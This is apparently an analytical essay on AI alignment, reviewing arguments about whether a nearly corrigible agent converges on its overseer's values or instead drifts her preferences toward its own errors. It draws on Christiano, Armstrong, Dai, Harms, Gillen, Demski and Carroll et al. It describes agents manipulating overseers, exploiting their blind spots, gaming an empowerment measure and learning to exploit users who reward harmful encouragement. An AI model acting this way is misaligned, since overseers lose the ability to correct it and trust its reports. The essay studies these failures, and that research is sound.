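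5. The agent's errors about the overseer's preferences therefore shrink from one version to the next.

Agents generally prefer successors that share their own preferences, so an ordinary agent with a distorted copy of someone's preferences would build successors with the same distortion. A corrigible agent would rather build successors that share its overseer's preferences. Many different starting points therefore lead to the same result, and Christiano calls this range of starting points a basin of attraction. He compares developing such systems to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam. He admits that this is a simplification and that some small changes to an agent would still prevent it from reaching that result.

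Christiano's argument relies on act-based agents, which accept correction because the overseer currently wants them to. Other agents might accept correction only because they share the overseer's long-term goals and expect correction to serve those goals. If such an agent were slightly wrong about the goals, it would become the overseer's adversary, so the argument does not apply to it.

None of the argument's premises concerns changes in the overseer. Christiano does discuss drift in the AI. When people combine agents into a more powerful one, its values may shift, and he expects the new agent to keep correcting the shift as long as it remains corrigible. It would do this by referring to the overseer's preferences. If those had shifted in the same direction, the agent would find less to correct and would stop too early.

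The conclusion therefore also requires that the preferences the agent is approximating do not move towards the agent's errors. This is a weaker assumption than that the overseer never changes. For example, if a user's standards change a little every month for reasons unrelated to her assistant, and the assistant closes 30% of the gap each month, it will keep following her standards with a lag of about three months.

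### A model with two rates

A simple model shows what happens when the extra premise fails. On some question, such as how much checking an answer needs, the overseer starts at 0 and the agent at 1. In each round, the agent closes a share k of the gap between them, and the overseer moves a share m of the gap towards the agent. The gap shrinks to 1 − k − m of its previous size each time, and the two meet at

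m / (m + k).

If m is 0, they meet at the overseer's starting point, as Christiano's argument predicts. Now suppose k is 0.3 and m is 0.1. These values are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

| Round | Overseer | Agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Eventually | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5. The overseer moves a tenth of each gap, so she moves 0.25 in all. By the end, the agent satisfies her completely, but a quarter of its original error remains and she now shares it.

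A developer who tracked only the gap would see it fall by 40% a round. It would fall just as fast if k were 0.4 and the overseer never moved, but then no error would remain. Progress looks faster when the overseer is easier to influence. If m were 0.3, the gap would fall by 60% a round, and the agent and overseer would meet halfway.

In this model, the agent and the overseer can settle at any point where they agree. Christiano's ravine illustrates this, but it is less reassuring than he intended. The walls push the two towards agreement, but nothing stops them from drifting together along the bottom, where they still agree.

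The model doesn't specify why the overseer's judgments shift towards the agent's. The agent may gain from persuading her, or she may get used to what it produces. The model also treats every such shift as a mistake, although the agent may sometimes be right.

### The original user or the current one

In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong asks whom a corrigible agent should keep in control. He gives the example of an ageing billionaire who knows he is going senile and wants to decide his will as he would have in his prime. But the billionaire underestimates his decline and has a flawed picture of who he used to be. The billionaire's valet could serve him as he is, as he was, or as he imagines he was.

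In the comments, Wei Dai argued that there is no basin if the agent defers to the original user, with the beliefs and values she had at the start. If the agent convinces her of something false, nothing pushes it back towards her original belief, because the person who corrects it no longer holds that belief. If the agent defers to the current user, Dai wrote, there may be a basin, but it is "a moving target which can be pushed around by the AI".

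Christiano chose the current user and agreed that this was the only way to have a basin, and that the user, the AI or anything else in the world could shift the basin. He wanted the AI to influence the user's values only in the way she wants, leaving her no worse off than if she had reflected normally. The AI could also be as cautious as a careful person about making irreversible commitments and risking changes in her values.

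This answer allows the agent to change the overseer, provided that she would endorse the way she is changing. In the model, this means m need not be 0. But the agent then has to know how she wants to change, and it has only an approximate idea of this too.

Dai replied that small errors about how a user wants her values to change could compound, and that no obvious basin protects against this. Each error changes the person who would have to notice the next one. Suppose each new version of the agent adds an error of 0.1 and reaches agreement with the user, its overseer, before the next version arrives. At the rates in the table, she moves by 0.025 each time. After 40 versions whose errors all point the same way, she has moved by 1, as far as the first agent was from her at the start. If the errors point in random directions, she typically moves only about 0.16 in total.

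The danger therefore depends on whether the errors have a common cause, such as a shared training method or an incentive to make the overseer easier to satisfy. Armstrong hoped his techniques would remove that incentive. He thought that at best they could turn an AI's manipulation into a random walk.

Dai also doubted that caution about values would work if every other field of thought were advancing very fast. He asked only for an AI as competent at moral philosophy as at science and persuasion, not one that never makes moral mistakes. Christiano saw this as part of a wider problem, that AI may have its greatest advantage over people in tasks with rapid feedback. That is a reason to take Dai's worry seriously, because an agent can quickly learn whether an argument persuaded someone but may need years to learn whether that person was right to be persuaded.

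### A second basin

Dai returned to the subject in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), which treats the overseer and the AI together as one agent that may have a distorted version of the overseer's true values. The overseer may give too much weight to a contemporary ideology, for instance. She may also have bad preferences about how her values should change, like powerful people who choose advisers to confirm what they already believe. Or she may make innocent mistakes in unfamiliar situations, such as when she reads messages that an AI has optimised to persuade her.

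Perfect deference to such an overseer won't by itself lead her to better values. Dai concludes that the safety of a corrigible AI depends on a second basin, around the overseer's true values. If that basin is broad, it would also help an AI that tried to learn human values directly and got them slightly wrong, so corrigibility would lose part of its special advantage.

To add the second basin to the model, suppose the overseer also moves a share r of the way back to 0 in every round because of her friends, her experience or her own second thoughts. If this pull lasts, both she and the agent end up at 0, however small r is, but it may take a long time. With r at 0.02 and the other rates as before, their shared error takes about 46 rounds to halve, and they almost agree throughout.

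Abram Demski guessed that there is a broad basin if people are "appropriately careful", though it may be thin in some directions. He imagined a system that works out values roughly as people do and checks its own reasoning for mistakes. If it started close enough to human standards of reasoning, it might remove mistakes faster than it made new ones. Dai asked how likely humanity was to be that careful when, by a generous count, three full-time researchers were studying the relevant questions in relation to AI risk.

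Another commenter defended Christiano by comparing two chains of AI systems. In one, each system takes its values from the system before it, so errors can accumulate. In the other, which is corrigible, every system refers back to "the same stable overseers". The commenter granted that people are not perfectly stable, but found it hard to believe that this instability would lead every system in the chain to the same mistake.

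This is a good answer if people's values change at random, but it doesn't help if the AI systems themselves change the overseers. The commenter acknowledged this exception but thought it would take a lot of "backbending" by the AI. The evidence on flattery suggests otherwise. In the trials by Cheng and colleagues, people became more convinced that they were in the right after one conversation with a chatbot that had only been told to agree with them.

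A third commenter thought it would be astonishing if people and a corrigible AI could reach only one stable outcome over several generations. People's opinions would depend on a society that the AI had helped to build, and the AI's behaviour would depend on their corrections. Any stable outcome would satisfy the people of the time, since otherwise they would correct the AI and it would change. Their satisfaction would therefore be no evidence that things had gone well, because people who stimulated the pleasure centres of their brains with electrodes might be satisfied too.

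### Would the overseer object to manipulation?

Christiano argues in his essay that if an approval-directed agent is considering an action precisely because it is manipulative, the agent should easily predict that the overseer would object. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 paper, had suggested that this seems easy only from a human point of view. Christiano disagreed. He thinks that telling whether a plan misleads someone is objectively fairly easy compared with inventing the plan, and that a more capable agent should be better at it.

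He limits most of this defence to situations like those in the agent's training. Even there, it is stronger against plots than against gradual influence. In another of Armstrong's examples, the billionaire wants to give his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas of what makes a charity good. The valet could lead him to care mainly about administrative costs. A commenter argued that an AI doing this would be incorrigible if its reason was that administrative costs are easier for it to check, but corrigible if its reason was that it had noticed how frugal the billionaire is.

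An AI with the first motive would shape its overseer to make its own job easier. But the billionaire might hear the same words in either case, so he can object to the manipulation only if he knows the AI's reasons. The commenter accepted that this would be hard to test and suggested that the AI describe the ways it could persuade him and ask which he would endorse. But an agent that steers people out of habit may not have a reason it could report.

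Christiano expected that questioning an AI about its aims would show either that it was behaving corrigibly or that it was constructing "an elaborate web of lies", with no unclear cases in between. Dai's honest adviser with a biased understanding of moral philosophy would pass this test and still lead the user astray, so the test is better at detecting lies than at detecting drift.

Letting the overseer decide what counts as manipulation is also a problem. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* argues that human goals are under-determined and manipulable, which makes it very hard to draw a principled line between counsel and manipulation. An overseer has to draw that line anyway, and it is one of the standards an agent might shift. Christiano wrote that if people are unhappy on average with how corrigible an act-based agent is, the agent must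 have misunderstood their preferences. But if the agent has made them easier to please, their happiness doesn't show that it understood the preferences they had before.

The defence still helps considerably. Suppose the overseer's objections prevented four fifths of her movement towards the agent, cutting m from 0.1 to 0.02. The two would then meet at about 0.06 instead of 0.25. This would be a large improvement for a single agent, but shifts could still accumulate in the way that worried Dai.

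Christiano expected a great deal of evidence on this long before AI became superintelligent. In the evidence so far, models that Williams and colleagues trained to win approval learned to recognise which simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. Because of that training goal, the models don't test Christiano's design, but they do show that an agent can use its skill at predicting people to exploit them as well as to respect their objections.

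### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, wants developers to make corrigibility an agent's only goal. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose AI models whose overriding aim is to empower a designated person or people (the *principal*) to guide, correct and control them. If asked to maximise a company's profits, such a model would first ask about the time frame and permitted methods, and make sure the principal could change or cancel the request.

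An agent with a final goal besides corrigibility may have a reason to protect that goal from correction. An agent whose only goal is corrigibility would keep itself running only to remain useful to its principal, and would stop when told to. Potham and Harms hypothesize that it might also look for ways to become better at empowering the principal, which would create a basin around full corrigibility.

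The proposal requires the agent to accept changes without resisting, deceiving or manipulating the principal. In a forum discussion, Harms questioned whether another researcher could reduce corrigibility to accepting shutdown without dropping the 2015 paper's rule against manipulation.

The ban can't cover every kind of influence, because people sometimes ask an agent to change how they think. One suggestion is to give a request such as "teach me about philosophy" a limited budget of approved influence. Harms found this promising but worried about loopholes. If a propagandist rewarded agents for brainwashing their principals, an agent might use its budget on a deal with the propagandist instead of on teaching.

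Harms also tried to define empowerment mathematically. His measure is how well things turn out for someone, on average, when her requests express her actual wants, minus how well they turn out when her requests express randomly chosen wants. Suppose a user is equally likely to want sourced or quick answers, and an answer is worth 1 if it matches what she wants and 0 otherwise. If the assistant always obeys, the first average is 1 and the second is 0.5, so the assistant scores 0.5. If it has conditioned her to ask for quick answers whatever she wants, both averages are 0.5 and it scores 0. Changing her actual wants wouldn't raise its score either, because the measure draws wants from a fixed list.

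Harms later withdrew this measure, which had seemed to remove the incentive altogether. The agent can also raise its score by lowering the average that the formula subtracts. In that average, the user's requests always match her real wants. In the first average, the formula draws the two separately, so they match only half the time. Suppose the assistant obeys her when her request doesn't match her real wants, and otherwise gives a terrible answer, worth −1 whatever she wants. The first average is then 0 and the subtracted one is −1, so the assistant scores 1. Real people usually ask for what they want, so they would usually get the terrible answer.

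Without a sound measure, the proposal depends on training an agent not to manipulate. Potham and Harms plan to test models with between 7 billion and more than 70 billion parameters. They plan to check, among other things, whether a model gradually manipulates or disempowers its principal, and whether its corrigibility erodes over a long period. But according to the notes to an October 2025 interview with Harms, essentially no empirical work on the proposal had followed by then.

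### When visible problems run out

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen points out that the proposal leaves an agent whose goals differ slightly from the principal's with a strong incentive to let the principal make certain mistakes, or to encourage them. The agent and the principal design the next version of the agent together, and the only thing stopping the agent from designing it to suit itself is that the principal doesn't want that. Harms relies on a strict preference against manipulation to outweigh this incentive. This preference resembles the penalty for deception that Soares and colleagues rejected in 2015.

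Gillen's main objection is that the process of improvement runs out of what he calls "fuel" once developers can no longer see problems or tell whether they have fixed them. He compares the process to building a cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. They can soon fix every leak that appears on the lake, but after that they learn little from more tests there and need a theory of how the ocean differs. He argues that AI developers lack such a theory and often make a fault disappear by training on examples of it, which may hide the cause.

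He gives examples of faults that could survive testing. An agent might seek the approval of an imagined overseer but not imagine her in more detail as it becomes more intelligent, so she becomes easy to fool. It might consult the overseer only when it thinks she knows more than it does, so it will eventually stop consulting her. Or it might know her blind spots so well that it avoids whatever she would notice while doing other things she would reject on reflection.

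Gillen is mainly concerned with faults in the agent, but the difficulty he describes would be worse if the overseer's judgments shifted. She would run out of visible problems sooner, because she would stop regarding some of them as problems.

One commenter asked why an agent couldn't warn its developers when it began to run into trouble. Gillen accepted that this might sometimes happen, but expected most such changes to be sudden, as when someone stops endorsing a habit as soon as she examines it. The commenter replied that people who lose their religion often do so in stages, with suspicions along the way. Gillen thought this was a decent comparison, in which the developers would be like a pastor trying to catch the doubts early, and he agreed that this can sometimes work.

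Another commenter argued that a capable agent would take over more and more of the work of finding out what people value, and that this process need not stop because the agent would always remain open to new evidence. Gillen replied that such an agent would stop deferring once enough updates had led it to believe it knew what people valued. The commenter was willing to accept this and let people become just one source of evidence. A change in one overseer might be less likely to lead such an agent astray, but that overseer could no longer rely on it to obey her if it had misunderstood human values.

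Harms has accepted much of Gillen's criticism. He still regards corrigibility as a more promising target than human values, but he now expects developers to run out of visible faults long before an agent is robustly corrigible. He adds that an agent that behaves almost corrigibly may still need a completely different design to become fully corrigible, so small improvements might never get it there. One defence is that developers need the basin to hold only for moderately capable systems, which they could use for limited work without scaling them up further. This is a more modest hope than Christiano's, and an agent used this way would also have less time to change its overseers.

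### What each version assumes

The basin argument assumes a fixed overseer if it claims that correction brings the agent closer to what the overseer wanted at the start. It then has to assume that the agent won't move her towards its mistakes, as the defence based on "the same stable overseers" does openly. If the argument claims that the agent gets closer to whatever she wants now, it doesn't need this assumption, but it establishes only that she and the agent will come to agree.

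Two versions of the argument rule out the problem by definition. Christiano's reply to Dai describes an agent that influences the user's values only as the user wants, and Harms's proposal describes one that doesn't manipulate its principal. An agent that fully met either description would have no incentive to make its overseer easier to satisfy. But the basin argument is about agents that are only nearly corrigible. Such an agent may still influence its overseer in ways these definitions exclude, and the definitions give no reason to expect it to improve.

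In his original case for act-based agents, Christiano goes further and argues that they have no such incentive. An agent that judges each action by present approval gains nothing from winning approval later, and it can predict that its overseer would object to manipulation. This is the best of the three answers to deliberate overseer-shaping, but it doesn't cover side effects or honest but one-sided advice. For those, the basin argument still needs something that corrects the overseer's judgment when it shifts.

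There is some evidence of such a pull. In the Swedish experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, about half of the shift that false reports caused in people's political answers had disappeared a week later. But those participants received only one false report on each issue and then went back to their ordinary lives. An assistant that someone consults every day could shift their views again before the earlier shift had faded.

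## Whose judgment counts when the agent can change it

A developer can tell an agent not to manipulate its overseer, but someone must still decide which influence counts as manipulation. A ban on all influence would make most assistants useless, because people ask for advice to change how they think. The person whose views changed is the natural judge, but her old and new views may lead to different conclusions about whether the assistant did anything wrong.

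### One donor and five standards

Suppose a woman with £1,000 to give away asks her assistant to teach her what makes a good charity. She has always given to the hospice in her town and has only vague ideas about what else might matter. The assistant could talk mainly about administrative costs, how many people each charity helps per pound, or particular people in need. She will probably come to care more about whatever it emphasises.

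If the standard is her views before the lesson, the assistant does wrong by persuading her to judge charities by their administrative costs, even if she ends up content. It also does wrong by giving her excellent evidence for funding a clinic abroad. Under this standard, the assistant gets no credit for teaching her what to value, even though she asked to learn it.

If her present views are the standard, she can judge each part of the lesson as it comes and stop whenever she likes. The paper *static vs dynamic alignment* calls this "dynamic" alignment, in contrast to "static" alignment with what she wanted when the AI was trained. It describes dynamic alignment as preferable, but static alignment as the kind developers are likely to end up with. The drawback of dynamic alignment is that she judges the tenth part of the lesson by standards that the first nine helped to form. Dai worried about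 this moving target in the debate over the corrigibility basin.

After the lesson, the user knows more about charities than she ever has, which is a reason to trust her later verdict over her earlier one. But if the assistant convinces her that administrative costs matter most, she will be glad it told her. She would have been just as glad if it had convinced her that results matter most, so her approval shows only that she was persuaded.

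We could instead ask what she would have come to think without the assistant. She might have read a newspaper guide that ranks charities by administrative costs. By this standard, the assistant would do no harm by teaching her to rank them the same way, but would be interfering if it taught her a better method. Nobody can observe what she would have thought, and "without the assistant" is vague, since she might have used a rival assistant, a search engine or nothing. Harms once suggested a similar stopgap, which penalises an AI for any change in a person's values compared with what they would be if it did nothing. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reports that he admitted this would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy.

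Finally, she may want to change in a particular way, for example by caring more about results and not letting sad photographs sway her. Following that wish fits her request best, because it lets the assistant change her mind while ruling out some ways of doing it. But the assistant still wouldn't know from this how to compare a year of schooling with a year of life. It could also influence the wish itself, for example by first persuading her that sensible donors are thrifty.

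### Armstrong's valet

Armstrong used the charity request and the valet who helps a billionaire write his will to argue that an agent can't keep people in control without knowing a great deal about what they value. In one version, the billionaire claims to care only whether his grandnephews were kind, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it with a little coaxing. Armstrong asks whether the valet should coax him, whether he should choose photographs that show the flatterers at their best even if coaxing fails, and whether he should manipulate the billionaire in conversation if only that would bring out the truth.

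Designers can fairly easily list methods that an agent must not use, such as threats, tricks and slanted facts, but Armstrong points out that banning those methods would protect nobody if an AI could convince anyone of anything in one gentle and enjoyable hour. Designers would have to judge the influence by its outcome, comparing what the person now values with what she ideally should value. The AI would therefore need most of a theory of human values, and Armstrong asks why it shouldn't then simply pursue those values.

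He allows the theory to be incomplete. The AI might know only a range of acceptable outcomes, or it might know that a person should value whatever is in a certain safe but not know what the safe contains.

The argument is strongest for an extraordinarily persuasive AI. Television advertisements and altered surveys influence people much less than such an AI would, so a list of forbidden methods could be quite useful for weaker systems. Armstrong accepts that moderate kinds of corrigibility are useful as "training wheels" while people work out something better. His last step is less convincing, because a developer who had a theory of human values might have made a mistake in it and would still want an agent that accepts correction.

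### Shah's appeal to motive

Rohin Shah replied that Armstrong was judging corrigibility by its results, but that it also depends on what the agent is trying to do. For Shah, a corrigible agent wants to help people and knows that it could be wrong about what they value. In the debate over the corrigibility basin, he therefore objected to advice about administrative costs if the AI gave it for its own convenience, but not if it suited a frugal billionaire. He thought almost any of the lessons Armstrong described would be acceptable if the AI had no ulterior motive.

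Developers could look for the assistant's motive by changing the circumstances, without knowing which charity is best. They might give it a database that makes results as easy to check as costs. If it then stops advising frugal donors to judge charities by costs, it probably gave that advice partly because costs were easier to check. If it gives the advice as readily to extravagant donors as to frugal ones, the donor's frugality probably wasn't part of its reason.

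But a harmless motive doesn't guarantee a good lesson. Dai's honest but biased adviser would pass the test, and an assistant that talks about costs out of habit might too.

A stricter rule would require the AI not to care what the donor ends up wanting. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc.* grants that this rule matches most people's intuitions about manipulation, but argues that it would make the AI a bad teacher. Nobody can explain something new and difficult without caring whether the listener understands. A good teacher notices that the donor has confused low costs with good results and works out how to correct her. The teacher is deliberately trying to change her beliefs about charities, and those beliefs affect what she wants from one. The AI must therefore be free to try to help her understand, but not to steer her toward opinions that suit the AI, though the same sentence may do both.

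### A reward function for each state of mind

In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues express the choice between standards mathematically. The usual model of an agent's task, a *Markov decision process*, has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates events. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change θ as well as the world.

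Over H steps, the agent's total reward is then

Σ R_?(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

where s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the action, and the designer must decide which cognitive state replaces the question mark. If one policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the decision makes no difference. If no such policy exists, the task is *normatively ambiguous*.

In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

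| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Scored by Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the AI scores each step by his reward function at that step. Over two steps, showing him the theories earns −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing earns 20. Over three steps, showing them earns 100, while doing nothing earns 30. An AI that plans three steps ahead therefore converts him, although he would have hated the idea.

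Carroll and colleagues compare this objective with seven others. Their results for Bob over three steps are as follows.

| Objective | Which reward function scores each step | What happens to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | His own at that step | Converted |
| Final | The one he has at the end | Converted |
| Initial | The one he had at the start | Left alone |
| Natural shifts | Those he would have had if the AI did nothing | Left alone |
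| Constrained real-time | His own at that step, but the AI may not alter how it develops | Left alone |
| Myopic | His own now, counting only the present step | Left alone |
| Privileged | One that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | All those he could come to have | Left alone |

The last objective, ParetoUD, is the paper's own proposal. It accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could have. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved under one reward function without becoming worse under another.

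Most of these objectives treat Bob well, but the paper also applies the same numbers to a second example. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want a nudge. Once energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at times when she is tired. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge her, but the two objectives that do so also convert Bob. Only the privileged objective can treat both well, and only if the designer tells it whose view is right in each case.

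Objectives that did well with Bob do badly in other examples. Derek longs to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that follows his initial wishes encourages him until he becomes one, and keeps encouraging him after he finds that he hates it, because it still goes by those initial wishes. So scoring by a person's original preferences can give an agent a reason to change them. The natural shifts objective has the same result, since Derek would have kept his ambition if the assistant had done nothing. A myopic recommender chooses clickbait, which pleases users now and disappoints them later. The constrained objective permits only inaction in most of the paper's examples, and ParetoUD permits only inaction for Bob and Diana.

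Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are small and chosen to expose failures, so an objective that fails Derek might still serve most people well. They also point out that people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. But the choice of objective already has consequences for chatbots. They compare the usual training on human feedback to the final objective, because people rate an answer after it may already have persuaded them.

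ParetoUD may be less restrictive for the donor than for Bob. A lesson on how to read a charity's accounts could help her whether she ends up caring about the hospice, low costs or results. A lesson telling her to judge charities by costs alone would not satisfy ParetoUD, because the version of her that cares about results would rather have had no lesson.

The table includes four of the five standards, as the initial, real-time, final and natural-shifts objectives. It omits her own view of how she wishes to change. The reward functions can score what happens but can't directly score a move from one reward function to another, a limitation Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Their results therefore don't show that the omitted standard fails.

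In an earlier paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues suggest that Facebook could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and take the answer into account. It could also ask afterwards whether they approved of any change. But a company may dislike the answers, and some people want to change in ways that nobody should help with.

### Four signs of manipulation

The same 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues finds four elements in existing definitions of manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Each is useful evidence but has hard cases.

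An incentive exists if training rewards the behaviour. A language model may also learn to pressure people from imitating characters in novels. It gains nothing from the reader's reaction, because training rewarded it only for matching the text. Looking only for a benefit from influencing the reader would miss this problem, so the paper recommends examining the whole training set-up, including the data.

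Requiring intent in a definition of manipulation helps distinguish a reliable strategy from an accident. Without that requirement, a random reply from an agent that is still learning would count as manipulation if it happened to be covert, harmful and well rewarded. But to establish intent, investigators need to know what the agent expected its reply to achieve, and a language model's expectations are hard to extract. The philosopher Marcia Baron requires less of human manipulators, who in her view need only intend some aim and be reckless about how they achieve it. An assistant that pursued approval by any means available might meet that description.

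Covertness depends on what the person doesn't know. If she is aware of the influence, the paper calls it persuasion when she accepts it and coercion when she doesn't. But the donor knows that her assistant is teaching her and may not know what it left out or how its developer trained it. The paper finds no general answer to which kinds of ignorance matter. Asking her whether she noticed any influence may also prompt her to say yes.

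Harm is a difficult test to apply when the influence does good. Changing the default answer on an organ-donor form greatly increases registrations because people tend to leave the default alone. This may save lives, but it works without getting people to think about the choice. Measuring harm also brings back the earlier question of comparison. Under one definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it, so we again need to know how the donor would have fared without the lesson.

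Developers' rules for their own models combine these elements in different ways. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or selectively emphasising some viewpoints. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, covers methods of influence in more detail. It allows influence through evidence, sound argument and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, and forbids exploiting psychological weaknesses. It treats influence that the model wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. It also permits reliance on the model that people would endorse on reflection.

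OpenAI's rule is close to Shah's test and has the same weakness. It misses an assistant that overstates administrative costs out of habit, because that assistant has no agenda. Anthropic's rule could catch that assistant if the assistant's argument is unsound. But an assistant that openly gives good arguments for judging charities by costs, and none against, might satisfy the wording of Anthropic's rule and still leave the donor with a lopsided view. OpenAI's concern with selective emphasis addresses this problem more directly. Reflection helps only if the donor can still reflect independently of what the assistant has taught her.

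### Feedback that should not count

Abram Demski's *Legitimate Deliberation* (2025) focuses on how a person came to her judgment, rather than on whether to follow her earlier or later self. People already judge decisions this way. For example, a court may refuse to enforce a contract that someone signed while drunk, without needing to decide whether it was a good bargain.

In Demski's account, Alice *endorses* Bob's opinion if she expects she would adopt it if she learned what it was. An AI shouldn't try to maximise endorsement, because it would probably do so by exploiting some flaw in how people decide what to trust. Demski uses *legitimacy* for the ideal that people ought to endorse, and treats their actual endorsement as imperfect evidence of it.

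The difference matters for an AI that learns from correction. Suppose an AI trusts all its own future beliefs and knows that its developers' feedback will shape them. If it can predict on Tuesday that they will say on Wednesday that it should have shut down, it shuts down on Tuesday. But if it could manipulate them into approving of the manipulation, it would trust that approval too. Demski proposes that the AI give weight to future feedback only to the extent that it expects the feedback to be legitimate, so that approval won by manipulation or by seizing control of the feedback system counts for nothing. Such an AI resembles the learner that knows a coached answer carries no information, but it also discounts feedback when it has manipulated what the overseer wants, not just what the overseer reports.

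Under this proposal, the donor's approval of the lesson would count for little if the lesson hid the case against judging charities by costs. Her approval would count for more if the assistant had made the best case for each criterion without a conclusion in mind and had given her and others the chance to object. These conditions all appear in Demski's long list of possible signs of legitimate reasoning. They allow the lesson to change her values without requiring anyone to decide first what those values should be.

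That is an advantage over judging by outcomes, but it doesn't fully avoid Armstrong's difficulty. Demski suspects that legitimacy is as complex as human values, and hopes that people and AI systems can refine their idea of it together, much as in the corrigibility basin argument. This is safe only if an approximate idea of legitimacy doesn't fail catastrophically. Demski acknowledges that it could, since an AI might rule out many ways of manipulating people but miss one.

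In the comments, a reader also objected that people have conflicting ideas of what makes reasoning legitimate, and that slight differences between those ideas could lead to very different outcomes. The reader advised moving gradually, through choices that each seem legitimate at the time. That may be the best anyone can do, but the user whose concern for sources fell two points at a time also found nothing wrong with any single step.
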